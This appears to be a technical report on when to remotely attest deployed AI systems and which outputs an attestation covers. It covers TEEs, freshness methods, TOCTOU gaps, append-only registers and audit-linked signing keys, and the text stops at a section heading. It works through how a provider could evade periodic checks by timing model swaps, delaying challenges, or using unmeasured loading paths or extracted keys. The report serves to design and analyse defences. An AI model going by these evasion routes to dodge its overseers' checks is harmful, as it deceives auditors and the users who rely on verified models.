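# When to attest a deployed AI system: at every inference or at intervals, and which outputs an attestation covers

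## What an attestation states and when it can be made

In remote attestation, one computer gives another signed evidence, called an attestation, of what software it has loaded, how that software is configured, and what hardware it runs on. Network operators want attestations so that they can keep compromised machines out, and companies want them before they hand confidential data to somebody else's server. More recently, remote attestation has spread to language models because the processors and GPUs that run them now support it in hardware. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) names Microsoft's confidential inference service as one result and mentions similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic.

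Suppose a hospital sends questions to a language model on a provider's servers. The hospital signed its contract because the model passed an outside audit in the spring. Today a doctor asked the model whether two drugs can be taken together. Since the audit, the provider may have updated the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), moved to a cheaper model or altered a filter, perhaps for good reasons. The answer might look much the same after such a change, so the doctor can't tell from the text whether it came from the model the auditor tested. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem among the field's open questions. The paper adds that a modern AI system usually consists of several models together with input and output filters, and that these change while the system is in use.

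### From a hash to a decision

The procedure starts with a measurement, which in this field means a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one digit in a file of model weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

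A hash from the provider's ordinary software is only as trustworthy as the provider, because whoever controls the software controls the hash it reports. The signed evidence therefore comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who administer it. Some TEEs hold a single program. Newer ones, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole simulated computer with its own operating system.

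*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) describes the attestation sequence on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Intel's trusted module hashes the components of the virtual machine when it is created. On request, the processor puts that hash into a report, along with any data supplied by the software inside, and protects the report with a keyed checksum. A separate Intel program verifies the checksum and signs the contents with a hardware-protected key, producing what Intel calls a quote. The provider's server sends the quote to the recipient, who verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the expected ones. Someone then decides whether to rely on the machine.

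The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, names the parties in *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document calls the whole arrangement RATS, for Remote ATtestation procedureS. The attester, here the provider's server, produces the evidence. Much of the literature calls it the prover. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result, and the relying party, here the hospital, acts on that result. The verifier relies on an endorser, usually the chip manufacturer, to vouch for the hardware, and on a reference value provider to supply the expected hashes. One organisation can hold several roles, so the hospital could run its own verifier.

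The hospital needs to get the expected hashes from the audit rather than from the provider. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) repeats an old warning that a hash only identifies a file and doesn't show how the file behaves. If the provider supplies the expected hash, a match shows the hospital only that the server runs the file the provider chose. Reuel and colleagues sketch a way to get the expected hash from the audit. The developer loads the whole model pipeline into TEEs, where the auditor studies it. The TEEs then issue a certificate for that pipeline, which goes into a public registry. Afterwards, a user can request a certificate with each answer and check whether it matches the one in the registry.

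Imamura would run the audit inside a TEE, so that one signed document links the hash of the weights to the test scores. Imamura concedes that a developer could still run many audits and publish only the flattering ones. Because the document records a finished computation, it can safely be months old, provided the manufacturer has not since revoked the hardware version that produced it. The evidence about the server that answered the doctor must be current.

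All of this assumes that no one extracts the signing key the manufacturer installed. Imamura cites an attack, TEE.fail, that extracts such keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. The attacker can then forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a provider has if it hosts its own servers. Imamura therefore wants a neutral party to host the machines that issue audit certificates.

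### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

An attestation from last month still carries a valid signature, so a provider that has changed the model since then could resend it. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes the common defence. The verifier generates a random challenge and sends it to the prover. The prover computes its evidence with the challenge included and returns it, and the verifier checks both the evidence and the challenge. The challenge is a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. Since the prover could not have known it in advance, the signature must have been made after the nonce was generated.

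Nonces are one of three methods that Birkholz and colleagues describe. The prover needs no clock, but nonces add a round trip, and the verifier has to store every nonce it has sent.

With timestamps, the prover signs the time along with the evidence, so the verifier does not have to send a challenge. Both sides then need clocks that agree and that an attacker cannot set back. Many TEEs have no such clock and can only read the time from the host machine, which is supposed to be untrusted.

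The remaining method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor periodically broadcasts a new identifier to everyone, provers include the latest one in their evidence, and a verifier accepts evidence with a current identifier. Many parties can share one identifier, so the verifier's bookkeeping does not grow with the number of machines. But an attacker who delays the broadcast can get a verifier to accept evidence from an earlier epoch, even though the attacker has since taken control of the machine.

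Evidence is called "fresh" here if it answers a live challenge, and "recent" if it is only known to be no older than some limit, which is all that a timestamp or an epoch identifier can establish. RFC 9334 uses "freshness" more broadly. Neither kind of evidence establishes the machine's state after the signature. RFC 9334 notes that this state can change immediately, and that the aim is only to limit the evidence's age to what the recipient will accept.

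### What goes into the measurement

For a confidential virtual machine, the launch hash covers only the initial contents of memory. Anything loaded later must be recorded separately to appear in the evidence. Linux can hash files as programs open them and add each hash to an append-only register that neither the guest operating system nor the host can overwrite.

Weights are usually loaded late too. Imamura proposes an arrangement for a proprietary model in which the hospital's verifier checks the hash of an open-source model server. That server hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the evidence. The verifier trusts the hash of the weights because it has checked the code that computed it.

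The system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of every question, also shapes answers, and providers tend to keep it private. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the owner instead publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the text without revealing it, and the verifier checks the attested hash against the commitment. The hospital could then tell that the prompt had changed without reading it.

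The same applies to sampling settings, which control how a model picks each next word. An audit run at one temperature (the setting for randomness) doesn't cover the model at other temperatures. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety benchmarks inside TEEs, used a temperature of 0.1 for summaries and 0.3 for detecting toxic text.

The GPU needs its own evidence, because a quote for the CPU alone gives no information about the chip that did most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100 measures its start-up code, firmware and confidential-mode status. In PAL\*M, the virtual machine has to obtain this evidence separately and include it with the CPU's.

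An attestation also gives no evidence about any other component outside the measurement. This is easy to miss with safety filters. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source safety filter into a TEE and attested that it ran on each response. The agent loads after the measurement so that its developer can keep it private, and in their experiments it called GPT-5.1 over an external connection. A hospital with such a proof would know that the filter ran, but not which model answered. The proof also doesn't establish that the filter works well. Llama Guard 3, the content filter in their tests, had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe text, so it missed nearly half.

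Hidden retrieval could also change a system's answers. If the provider quietly adds passages from a drug database to each question, the answers change while the weights and their hash stay the same. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing records of calls to language models, states that its signatures do not show whether a provider used hidden prompts or hidden retrieval, or exactly which model weights it ran.

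### Four occasions for attesting

A provider can make an attestation at several points in the life of a service.

| Timing | What sets it off | What can happen between the evidence and an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The machine boots or the model server loads | Anything up to the next restart |
| Fixed interval | A timer | Anything within one interval |
| Connection | A client opens an encrypted session | Anything up to the end of the session |
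| Every inference | A request for an answer | Very little, if the evidence includes a hash of the answer |

Periodic attestation runs on a schedule, regardless of what the system outputs in between. The intervals vary widely. Keylime, an attestation framework for machines with a dedicated security chip, attests every 2 seconds by default, according to *ESAU* (2026), which also finds that earlier research offers no practical standard for choosing the interval. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential servers, attests whenever it issues a machine's certificate, and certificates can last for hours. *AttestLLM* (2025) periodically checks the weights of models that run on a user's device. Each time a timer fires, the TEE checks a few randomly chosen layers of the model rather than all of them.

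Evidence generated on a timer has an inherent disadvantage in age, which *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) works out for vehicles that exchange messages with roadside equipment. If the prover generates evidence at *t*ₐ, the request arrives at *t*ᵣ and the decision is made at *t*_d, then the evidence is *t*_d − *t*ₐ old at the decision. With a timer, the evidence already exists when the request arrives (*t*ₐ ≤ *t*ᵣ), so it is at least as old as the waiting time, *t*_d − *t*ᵣ. Evidence generated on request can be much younger than the waiting time, even when the decision comes too late to be useful.

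Attesting each connection addresses a different worry, about where the doctor's question goes. According to *C8s*, a report proves that certain code ran "at some point on genuine hardware", but the machine at the other end of the hospital's connection may be a different one. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this by accepting the connection, reading the question and relaying it to the genuine service. The hospital would get a correct answer and notice nothing. The paper's remedy is to tie the evidence to the key exchange of that one connection. It distinguishes this from periodic schemes that happen to renew for every session, because their frequency is a policy that the operator can relax. The scheme in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*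 (2026) also attests once per session, with a fresh challenge, and then signs a short record of each exchange, similar to the inference receipt.

Per-inference attestation produces new evidence for each output and binds it to that output. For every input, Jin and colleagues' system requests an attestation that includes a hash of the input and response together, so nobody can reuse the attestation for a different response. *Trusted Model Environment* rejects attesting every inference because of the overhead. Instead, the TEE attests a signing key once and uses that key for everything afterwards.

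### When the state was measured, signed and checked

An attestation's age can be counted from when the evidence was signed or from when the system was measured. For example, a provider's server starts on Monday and finishes hashing the model's weights at 6:10 a.m. On Thursday at 2 p.m., a hospital connects and its verifier sends a nonce. The server signs its evidence one second later, and the verifier approves it one second after that. A doctor receives an answer from the model at 2:20. The evidence is then 20 minutes old counting from the signature, but more than 80 hours old counting from the measurement. The longer span is the attestation gap, the time between the measurement an attestation rests on and the output it is supposed to cover.

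The nonce does nothing to reveal the gap. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may generate a value at boot, store it, and sign it only once a nonce arrives. They give separate tests for the two ages. If the verifier sent the nonce at NS and appraised the evidence at RG, the evidence is fresh when

RG − NS < threshold.

To find out whether the value inside is recent, the verifier has to add the delay between the creation of the value (VG) and the generation of the evidence (EG):

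(RG − NS) + (EG − VG) < threshold.

In the hospital's case, the first quantity is two seconds and the second is nearly 80 hours, so with a limit of one hour, the evidence passes the first test and fails the second. The second test works only if the verifier trusts the prover to report EG − VG correctly.

Attesting at every inference does not by itself mean measuring the program at every inference. Jin and colleagues create a new signature for each input and bind it to the answer, but the hash of the filter program in that signature dates from when the program loaded.

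The time of the check also matters, because the verifier's information goes out of date. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the provider obtains a result from a verifier once and shows it to many customers. If the chip manufacturer revokes the machine's firmware version at noon and the hospital then accepts a result from that morning, the hospital relies on a machine that a new check would reject. Birkholz and colleagues advise the relying party to check the result's age again when it acts on the result, not only when it receives it.

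Whether 80 hours is too long depends on what could have changed in the meantime. For training data, Chantasantitam and colleagues base the frequency of measurement on where the data is stored. Data that stays in the TEE's protected memory needs measuring only once, at loading, because nobody outside can alter it there. Data on an ordinary disk needs a new measurement at each use, since the machine's operator can rewrite it at any moment. If the hospital's model server rereads its weights from such a disk on Wednesday without hashing them again, Thursday's attestation still describes the weights as they were on Monday. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which a system changes after passing a check but before anyone relies on the result.

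## Theory: which outputs a periodic attestation covers

Suppose the hospital's verifier checks the model server at 1 p.m. and 2 p.m., and both times the hash of the weights matches the audited one. At 1:20 the provider switches to a cheaper model, and at 1:40 it switches back. A doctor who asks a question at 1:30 gets an answer from a model that no auditor has tested, and the hospital can't detect the switch from either attestation.

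This is the TOCTOU problem again, except that here the provider undoes the change before the next check. Banks and colleagues use the term for a different attack, in which a compromised device answers a challenge with an earlier, clean result. Nonces prevent that attack, but they don't help the hospital, because both of its attestations were fresh and correct.

Most of the theory comes from research on sensors and other small devices, where the threat is malware that infects a device, runs and erases itself before the next check. A provider that swaps models between checks poses nearly the same problem for a verifier. The main difference is that the provider already runs the server, so it doesn't have to break in as malware does.

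### Measuring on a schedule

In ordinary attestation a device measures itself when a verifier asks. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, separated the measuring from the asking. Their device measures itself on a timer and stores the results, and the verifier collects them when it likes. A measurement at time t is

M_t = (t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t)))

Here mem_t is the content of memory at time t, H is a hash function, and MAC_K is a keyed checksum that nobody can compute without the key K. The hardware lets only the measurement code read K. The device can keep its records in ordinary memory because malware can delete or scramble them but can't forge one, and a missing record is a sign of trouble.

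The scheme has two intervals. T_M, the time between measurements, determines how long malware can stay without leaving a record. T_C, the time between collections, determines how long the verifier may take to find out. At collection the newest record is anywhere from zero to T_M old, and T_M/2 on average. Frequent collection adds almost no work for the device. On a 1 GHz test board with 10 MB of memory, the device needed 0.015 milliseconds to hand over its records and 285.6 milliseconds to make a new one.

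If the hospital's server measured itself on the hour and the verifier collected the records at midnight, a permanent switch at 1:20 p.m. would appear in the 2 p.m. record. The hospital wouldn't learn of it until midnight, but it could then withdraw every answer given after 1 p.m., the time of the last good record. It still couldn't vouch for that morning's answers, because the provider might have switched and switched back between any two good records.

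ERASMUS also needs a clock that software on the device cannot set. Otherwise, malware could stay through a measurement, delete the record, turn the clock back and leave. The device would then fill the same slot with a clean record. This requirement is awkward for model servers because many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own.

### Changes that someone undoes before the next check

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) argues that a series of measurements leaves gaps, however short the interval. In one example, a verifier attests a city's energy consumption sensors once per billing cycle. An attacker changes the software to report false readings, then restores the original just before the check. Keeping the schedule secret may not help, since malware can detect an attestation request and erase itself before the measurement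 starts.

In principle, a device could measure itself so often that no malware could infect it and erase itself between measurements. In the paper's example, the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to infect the device, act and erase itself, so the device's own application must run for less than a million cycles between measurements. Measuring 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, about half a second on the processors in question, which leaves the application less than 1/(1 + 3.6), or 21.7%, of the processor's time. An attacker who only wants to flip one output signal needs far fewer than a million cycles, and stopping that attack would leave the application even less time.

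The paper therefore requires more than a correct measurement, and it defines this requirement as a game between a verifier and an attacker.

1. The verifier picks a past moment t₀ from which it wants assurance. To cover the last two hours, it sets t₀ two hours before the attestation.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and may call the attestation routine as often as it likes.
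3. At a later time t_att the verifier sends a challenge.
4. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the response as proof of the expected content M, although the memory differed from M at some moment between t₀ and t_att.

An attestation scheme is TOCTOU-secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can win with more than negligible probability. If a scheme meets this definition, a passed check covers the whole period since t₀. ERASMUS and ordinary attestation with a nonce do not meet it, because an attacker can win against either by restoring M before the next measurement.

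To meet the definition, the paper proposes RATA, a small hardware module that monitors the processor's write signals. One of its two versions, for devices with a trustworthy clock, stores the current time whenever anything writes to program memory. The attestation covers this stored time, and the device resets itself if software tries to alter it. Malware has to write to program memory to erase itself, which updates the stored time. The verifier checks the hash as usual and also checks that the last modification came before t₀.

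Many cheap devices have no such clock, so the other version uses the verifier's challenges as time marks. Suppose the verifier sends challenge 17 at 10:00, just after the device has started. The module stores 17, and the verifier records when it sent the challenge. At 11:00 the verifier sends challenge 18. If nothing has written to program memory since 10:00, the record still holds 17, which shows the verifier that the memory has not changed for an hour. If something has, the module replaces 17 with 18 before the device computes its response. The record then shows that a change took place between 10:00 and 11:00, but not exactly when.

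This works only if the device authenticates each request and the verifier never repeats a challenge. Otherwise malware could make its change, replay challenge 17, and restore the record the verifier expects.

RATA's two versions add only between 1.4% and 4.8% to the logic of the processor on which the researchers built them. RATA can also save time when the record shows no change since the last full check, because the device can then attest the 32-byte record alone rather than all of its program memory. For 4 KB of program memory, this takes about a tenth of the time.

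The proofs hold for microcontrollers with about 64 KB of addressable memory and cover only program memory, because these devices cannot execute code from anywhere else. A language model's answers depend mostly on its weights, which a server holds as data, so a server version of RATA would have to monitor writes to the memory that holds the weights, in the GPU as well as the CPU.

### Append-only registers

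Confidential servers offer something weaker, a set of registers that software can add to but cannot rewind. The design comes from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with 24 such registers. As Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, explain, software cannot write a value into a register directly. It can only submit data, and the chip then hashes the old value together with the data:

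register ← h(register ∥ data)

The ∥ sign means that one string follows the other. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* that Intel's TDX has four runtime registers that follow the same rule. A fifth register holds the hash of the machine's initial firmware and never changes. The processor includes all five in every quote.

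Under this rule, the server cannot hide a switch that was recorded in the register. Suppose the register holds R after the server loads the audited model. Loading the cheaper model changes it to h(R ∥ cheap). Loading the audited model again changes it once more, but not back to R, because nobody knows how to find data that hashes to a chosen value. The server also keeps a log of the entries. The verifier repeats the hashing from the log, checks the result against the signed register, and learns that the server loaded the audited model, then the cheaper one, then the audited one again.

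With a complete record of this kind, the attestation interval affects only how soon the verifier finds out about a switch and how precisely it can date the switch, not whether it finds out. If the hospital attests at 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. and finds two new entries at 2 p.m., it knows that another model ran at some point in those five hours, and it has to doubt all the answers from that period. The log may contain times, but they come from a clock that the provider may control.

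All of this depends on every change being recorded in the register. RATA's hardware detects each write itself, but a server's register contains only what software has submitted. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes how to connect a TDX register to the Linux facility that hashes files as programs open them, which required changes to the kernel. If a model server downloaded new weights straight into memory, it would open no file, so the register would stay at R.

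A restart can also erase the evidence, because it resets the registers to their initial value. The provider could restart the server with the cheaper model, then restart it with the audited one, and the register would again hold R. RATA avoids this problem by counting every reset as a modification. On a server, the start-up software could generate a new random key each time and add the public half to a register, so that no two starts would produce the same value. Yang and colleagues record such a public key in a register, but they do so to tie later signatures by their management program to the measured machine.

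Not every processor has these registers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) finds equivalents in Arm's confidential computing architecture but only a launch-time hash in AMD's SEV-SNP. On an AMD server, the software would have to keep its record elsewhere, such as in a simulated TPM.

Even where the registers exist, engineers may decide against logging every change. Yang and colleagues built their system on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over many servers in units called pods. They decided against adding each new pod to a register because pods come and go constantly, the verifier would need the full history of every pod the machine had ever admitted, and the log would grow without limit. In their design, the register records the platform during set-up and does not change afterwards. When a pod requests a quote, the management program puts a hash of the pod's specification into the quote,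 so a client that gets a quote from the pod serving it can identify that pod. But a pod that started and stopped between two quotes leaves no trace in the registers, so the verifier cannot tell from the later quote that it ran.

### Outputs at risk between two checks

Without a complete record, coverage depends on the schedule of checks. The figures below are calculated for a hypothetical service and assume that every check hashes the weights currently in use. A server that only re-signs its start-up hash every hour would not detect any later change to the weights.

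Let T be the time between checks and λ the number of outputs per second. If the provider changes the model at a random moment and leaves it changed, half an interval remains on average until the next check, so the changed model produces an average of λT/2 outputs before the verifier can notice. If the change comes right after a check, the changed model produces λT outputs. A service that answers 50 requests a second and attests hourly would give 90,000 answers from the changed model on average, and 180,000 at worst.

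Periodic checks may miss a temporary change entirely. If the change lasts for a time d shorter than T and starts at a random point in the cycle, the chance that a check falls within it is d/T. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses the same ratio in a game-theoretic model in which an attacker and a defender repeatedly take a resource back from each other at regular intervals. With hourly checks and a six-minute change, the chance is 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the wrong model produces 18,000 answers undetected.

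It is fair to assume a random starting point for accidents, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version and rolling it back six minutes later, but not for a provider that wants to deceive. If the provider knows the schedule, it can make the change after one check and undo it before the next, with zero chance of detection. The change can also last much longer than six minutes. Even if each swap takes two minutes, the cheaper model can answer for 56 minutes of every hour, producing 168,000 answers an hour while every attestation passes.

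The obvious remedy is to check at unpredictable times. In a Poisson schedule, a check is equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one took place. If the checks are T apart on average, the chance that none falls within a period d is exp(−d/T), so the chance of catching a change that lasts for d is 1 − exp(−d/T). For a six-minute change and checks one hour apart on average, this is 9.5%. It is slightly below 10% because two random checks sometimes fall within the same six minutes.

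The bunching also lengthens the wait for the next check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) compares the two schedules by predictability and by how efficiently they space their moves, and the Poisson schedule spaces its moves less efficiently in order to be less predictable. Because that schedule is memoryless, the average wait for the next check is always T, not T/2 as with evenly spaced checks, and a single wait has no upper limit. With an average of one check an hour, about 5% of waits last longer than three hours.

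| Schedule | Chance of catching a six-minute change | Wrong answers before the check that finds a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, change begins at random | 10% | 90,000 on average, 180,000 at most |
| Hourly, provider knows the schedule | 0% | 180,000 if the change begins right after a check |
| Poisson, one check an hour on average | 9.5% | 180,000 on average, no maximum |

The 9.5% chance of detection rises if the provider repeats the change. After 24 changes of six minutes each, the chance that a Poisson schedule has caught at least one is 1 − exp(−2.4), or 91%. A provider that cheated for six minutes a day would probably be caught within a month. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) makes a similar argument about malware in a car's control units: the chance of detection rises with every attestation, and the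 chance that the malware escapes forever goes to zero. If the provider knows the schedule, repetition does not raise the chance of detection, because each attempt carries no risk.

Keeping the checks unpredictable takes more than drawing random numbers. Carpent and colleagues suggest deriving each interval from the device's secret key and hiding the timer from all other software. They also allow a minimum interval, so a provider that can tell a check has just happened knows that no other will come until the minimum has passed. A Poisson schedule has no such safe period.

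When the verifier sends a request instead, the request has to cross the provider's network, so the provider could hold it back, restore the audited model and only then let the server answer. A deadline helps if an honest server needs a known time to hash its weights. The verifier can then reject answers that take noticeably longer, and a provider that first needs two minutes to reload the model will miss the deadline. *AttestLLM* applies a similar rule on users' devices, where the TEE stops the program if no response arrives within the expected time.

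AttestLLM also measures its interval in generated tokens (the word fragments that a model produces) rather than minutes, so the amount of text at risk between two checks stays the same when traffic rises. With a fixed hourly schedule, a tenfold increase in traffic puts ten times as many answers at risk.

Checking only some layers, as AttestLLM does to save time, lowers the chance of detection at each check. Suppose a model has 32 layers and each check hashes four of them at random. If the provider has replaced the whole model, the first check will catch it. If the provider has altered only one layer, each check has a one-in-eight chance of catching the change, so detection takes eight checks on average. In the hourly example, the altered model would by then have run for seven and a half hours and given 1.35 million answers.

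### A service on many machines

Large services run on many servers, and an attestation from one gives no evidence about the others. If 20 of a provider's 100 servers run the cheaper model and the verifier attests one server at random, it has a 20% chance of picking one that runs the cheaper model. If the provider's equipment decides which server receives the attestation request, the chance may well be zero.

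Attesting all the servers in turn isn't enough if the provider can predict when each will be checked. Suppose the verifier checks the 100 servers in a fixed order, one every 36 seconds, so that each is checked once an hour. A provider that knows the order can install the cheaper model on each server right after its check and remove it just before the next. If each swap takes two minutes, about 93 of the servers would be running the cheaper model at any moment, and every check would still pass.

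Frolikov, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)*, distinguish the gap between two checks of the same device from the gap between checks of different devices. In their example of the second gap, device A passes its check, and then an attacker compromises it. Because of a network delay, device B runs its check only after the compromise, and also passes. The verifier has two good reports and concludes that both devices are clean, although A is not.

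TRAIN, a scheme by Frolikov and colleagues, makes all the devices attest at the same moment. If the devices have accurate clocks, the verifier's request specifies the time. If they don't, each device works out how long to wait from its distance to the verifier. The request spreads from device to device, so devices near the start of the chain wait longer than those near the end. For a chain 10,000 devices deep, with a delay of one millisecond at each step, Frolikov and colleagues calculate that the first and last attestations would be 10,000 milliseconds apart without coordination and about one millisecond apart with it. The remaining difference comes from drift in the devices' timers. The calculation assumes equal delays at every step, and the working prototype consisted of three circuit boards.

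Checking all servers simultaneously prevents the provider from moving the cheaper model between servers to avoid the verifier, but a provider that knows when the check will happen could still restore every server just beforehand. TRAIN prevents this only because it requires each device to have either RATA or CASU, a design whose hardware blocks unauthorised changes to the program.

Attesting everything at once also conflicts with keeping a service available. Carpent and colleagues list one advantage of scheduled measurement as letting devices in a group take turns, so that only a fraction are busy at any time. A model service would have to choose between pausing all its servers together and staggering the checks, which would let the provider evade them. RATA eases the conflict for small devices, since attesting a 32-byte record takes little time.

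If every machine keeps a trustworthy record of its last modification, the verifier doesn't need simultaneous checks at all. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues prove that a whole group was in a valid state from the latest of the modification times to the earliest of the verifier's requests:

(max[t(LMT₁), …, t(LMTₙ)], min[t(Req₁), …, t(Reqₙ)])

Here machine i is known to have been unchanged since t(LMTᵢ), and the verifier sent its request to that machine at t(Reqᵢ). Suppose a provider's three servers last changed on Monday at 6:10, Tuesday at 11:00 and Wednesday at 9:00, and the verifier contacts them on Thursday at 14:00:00, 14:00:05 and 14:00:20. If all three pass, the whole service ran the approved model from Wednesday at 9:00 until Thursday at 14:00:00. If the third server had instead last changed on Thursday at 14:00:03, the latest change would come three seconds after the earliest request.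 No window would exist, and the verifier couldn't rule out that the cheaper model was always on some server it wasn't checking at the time.

The result covers only the machines on the verifier's list. TRAIN's verifier starts with the identifiers of all the devices and records which ones fail to respond. A provider might serve customers from a server that it never listed. To rule this out, the hospital needs a link between each answer it receives and an attested machine.

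### When one attestation at start-up is enough

An attestation made at start-up covers every output the server produces until it next restarts, if two assumptions are true. The first is that isolation holds, so nobody can change the protected memory from outside or take control of the software within it. The second is that the server has no unmeasured loading path, meaning no way to load anything that affects its answers without recording a hash of it. If both are true, the model that answered the doctor on Thursday is the one the server measured 80 hours earlier, on Monday.

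Repeating the attestation would then show only that the server was still running. Frolikov and colleagues treat devices with CASU this way. Only an authenticated update can alter the program on these devices, so the verifier sends a random challenge instead of requesting a measurement. The device returns a keyed hash of the challenge to show that it is still there.

Isolation can fail in several ways. An attacker who extracts the manufacturer's key from the chip, as in the TEE.fail attack, can forge attestations however often they are required. The isolating layer can also change after start-up. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how an administrator can update Intel's trusted module while the machine is running, as long as the update log has room. Such an update may well repair a security flaw, but a quote taken before it describes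 the machine with the old module.

An attacker may also exploit a bug in the measured software, for example with a malformed request that makes the model server run the attacker's instructions. The files still have the right hashes, and the server may continue to produce valid quotes. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) specifies what must hold for trust established at loading to survive if the application is compromised after loading. The application must not be able to give itself new memory permissions, jump into the protected code, alter that code through the operating system or use interrupts to gain higher privileges. The protected services must also check whatever the application sends them. Yang and colleagues' guarantees exclude flaws in application-level protocols, side channels and bugs in the processor's microcode.

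More frequent attestation does little against any of these failures, because the hospital would receive either the same start-up hash with a newer signature or a forgery.

Unmeasured loading paths are more ordinary, and a provider may open one without bad intent. Yang and colleagues give the example of Confidential Containers, a widely used way of running programs in protected virtual machines. It attests the operating system but not the container images that hold the applications, because hashing large images into the registers would take too long. A client can tell that a trusted operating system is running, but not which model server runs on top of it. *AttestLLM* considers an attacker who adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. Every layer would still match its expected hash, so the scheme also tracks which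 memory pages the operating system allocates to the model.

A provider can close some of these paths in advance. In Yang and colleagues' design, the operating system disk has a tree of hashes over all its blocks, and the start-up measurement includes the tree's root. The server can check each block it reads against that root, even days later, and detect any alteration. If the weights were on such a disk, the server could reread them on Wednesday and Monday's measurement would still apply, but nobody could update the model in place. Yang and colleagues accept this restriction for the privileged parts of their system, where any change requires a restart and a new measurement.

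## Specifications: tying an output to an attestation made earlier

If isolation holds and the server measures everything it loads, a start-up attestation covers all of that server's later outputs. The hospital still has to know that a particular answer came from that server. It has an audit report from the spring, an attestation from Monday and an answer from Thursday, and it needs evidence that links the three.

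Most specifications link an output to an earlier attestation in a similar way. An auditor publishes a certificate with the hash of the model it tested. At deployment, the provider's server produces an attestation showing that its software loads a model with that hash. The server's TEE generates a signing key pair and puts the public key in the attestation. The server signs each answer with the private key. The hospital traces an answer back from its signature to the key, then to the attestation and the audit.

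### From the audit to the running server

In the registry scheme described earlier, each answer's certificate must match the audited one exactly. If the provider corrects an output filter, every later answer has a certificate that matches no audit, even if the correction made the system safer. Providers change their systems more often than auditors can examine them, so mismatches would be common. Doctors would also need a warning about mismatches as noticeable as the one a browser shows for a website without a valid certificate.

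*Attestable Audits* turns the idea into a protocol for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. A TEE starts from a published software image, generates an encryption key pair and attests the public key. The provider uses that key to encrypt the weights it sends in, and the auditor does the same with the test code and data, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox and publishes the score in a public log with an attestation. According to the paper's text, this attestation binds the hashes of the model and the tests to the score. But in the pseudocode the TEE signs only the hashes, so an engineer who copied it exactly would leave the score unsigned.

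To answer questions, a new TEE downloads the audit's attestation and includes it in its own. When the provider loads the model, the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one. The TEE then runs the doctor's question and makes a fresh attestation:

A = Attest(H(M), p, x, R)

Here H(M) is the hash of the model, p the prompt, x the answer and R the audit score. This is per-inference attestation, so the server needs no signing key of its own. Each session gets a new TEE with empty memory, which keeps the attestation gap short, but the provider has to load the model again for each session. In the prototype, copying the model into the TEE took up to two minutes.

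The prototype ran an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, where the model had to run on a CPU. To save memory, it used weights compressed to four bits each. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and repeated the test without a TEE.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
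| No TEE, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No TEE, 8 cores, same hourly price as the TEE | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No TEE, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 |

The TEE cost 2.2 times as much as the CPU without one and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the plain CPU with the GPU. The TEE slowed generation by about 10%. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU, and by the paper's estimate, a TEE with a GPU could bring the overhead down to about five times. The timings cover only token processing, not loading the model or attesting each reply.

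The protocol also lets a provider audit a smaller model than the one it deploys. A TEE compresses the full model and attests that the compressed file came from it, and the provider can then offer the audit of the compressed model as an approximation of an audit of the full one. The attestation gives no evidence that the two models behave alike, and the paper's results suggest caution about assuming they do. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the TEE scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model on the GPU scored 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

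### A signing key attested once

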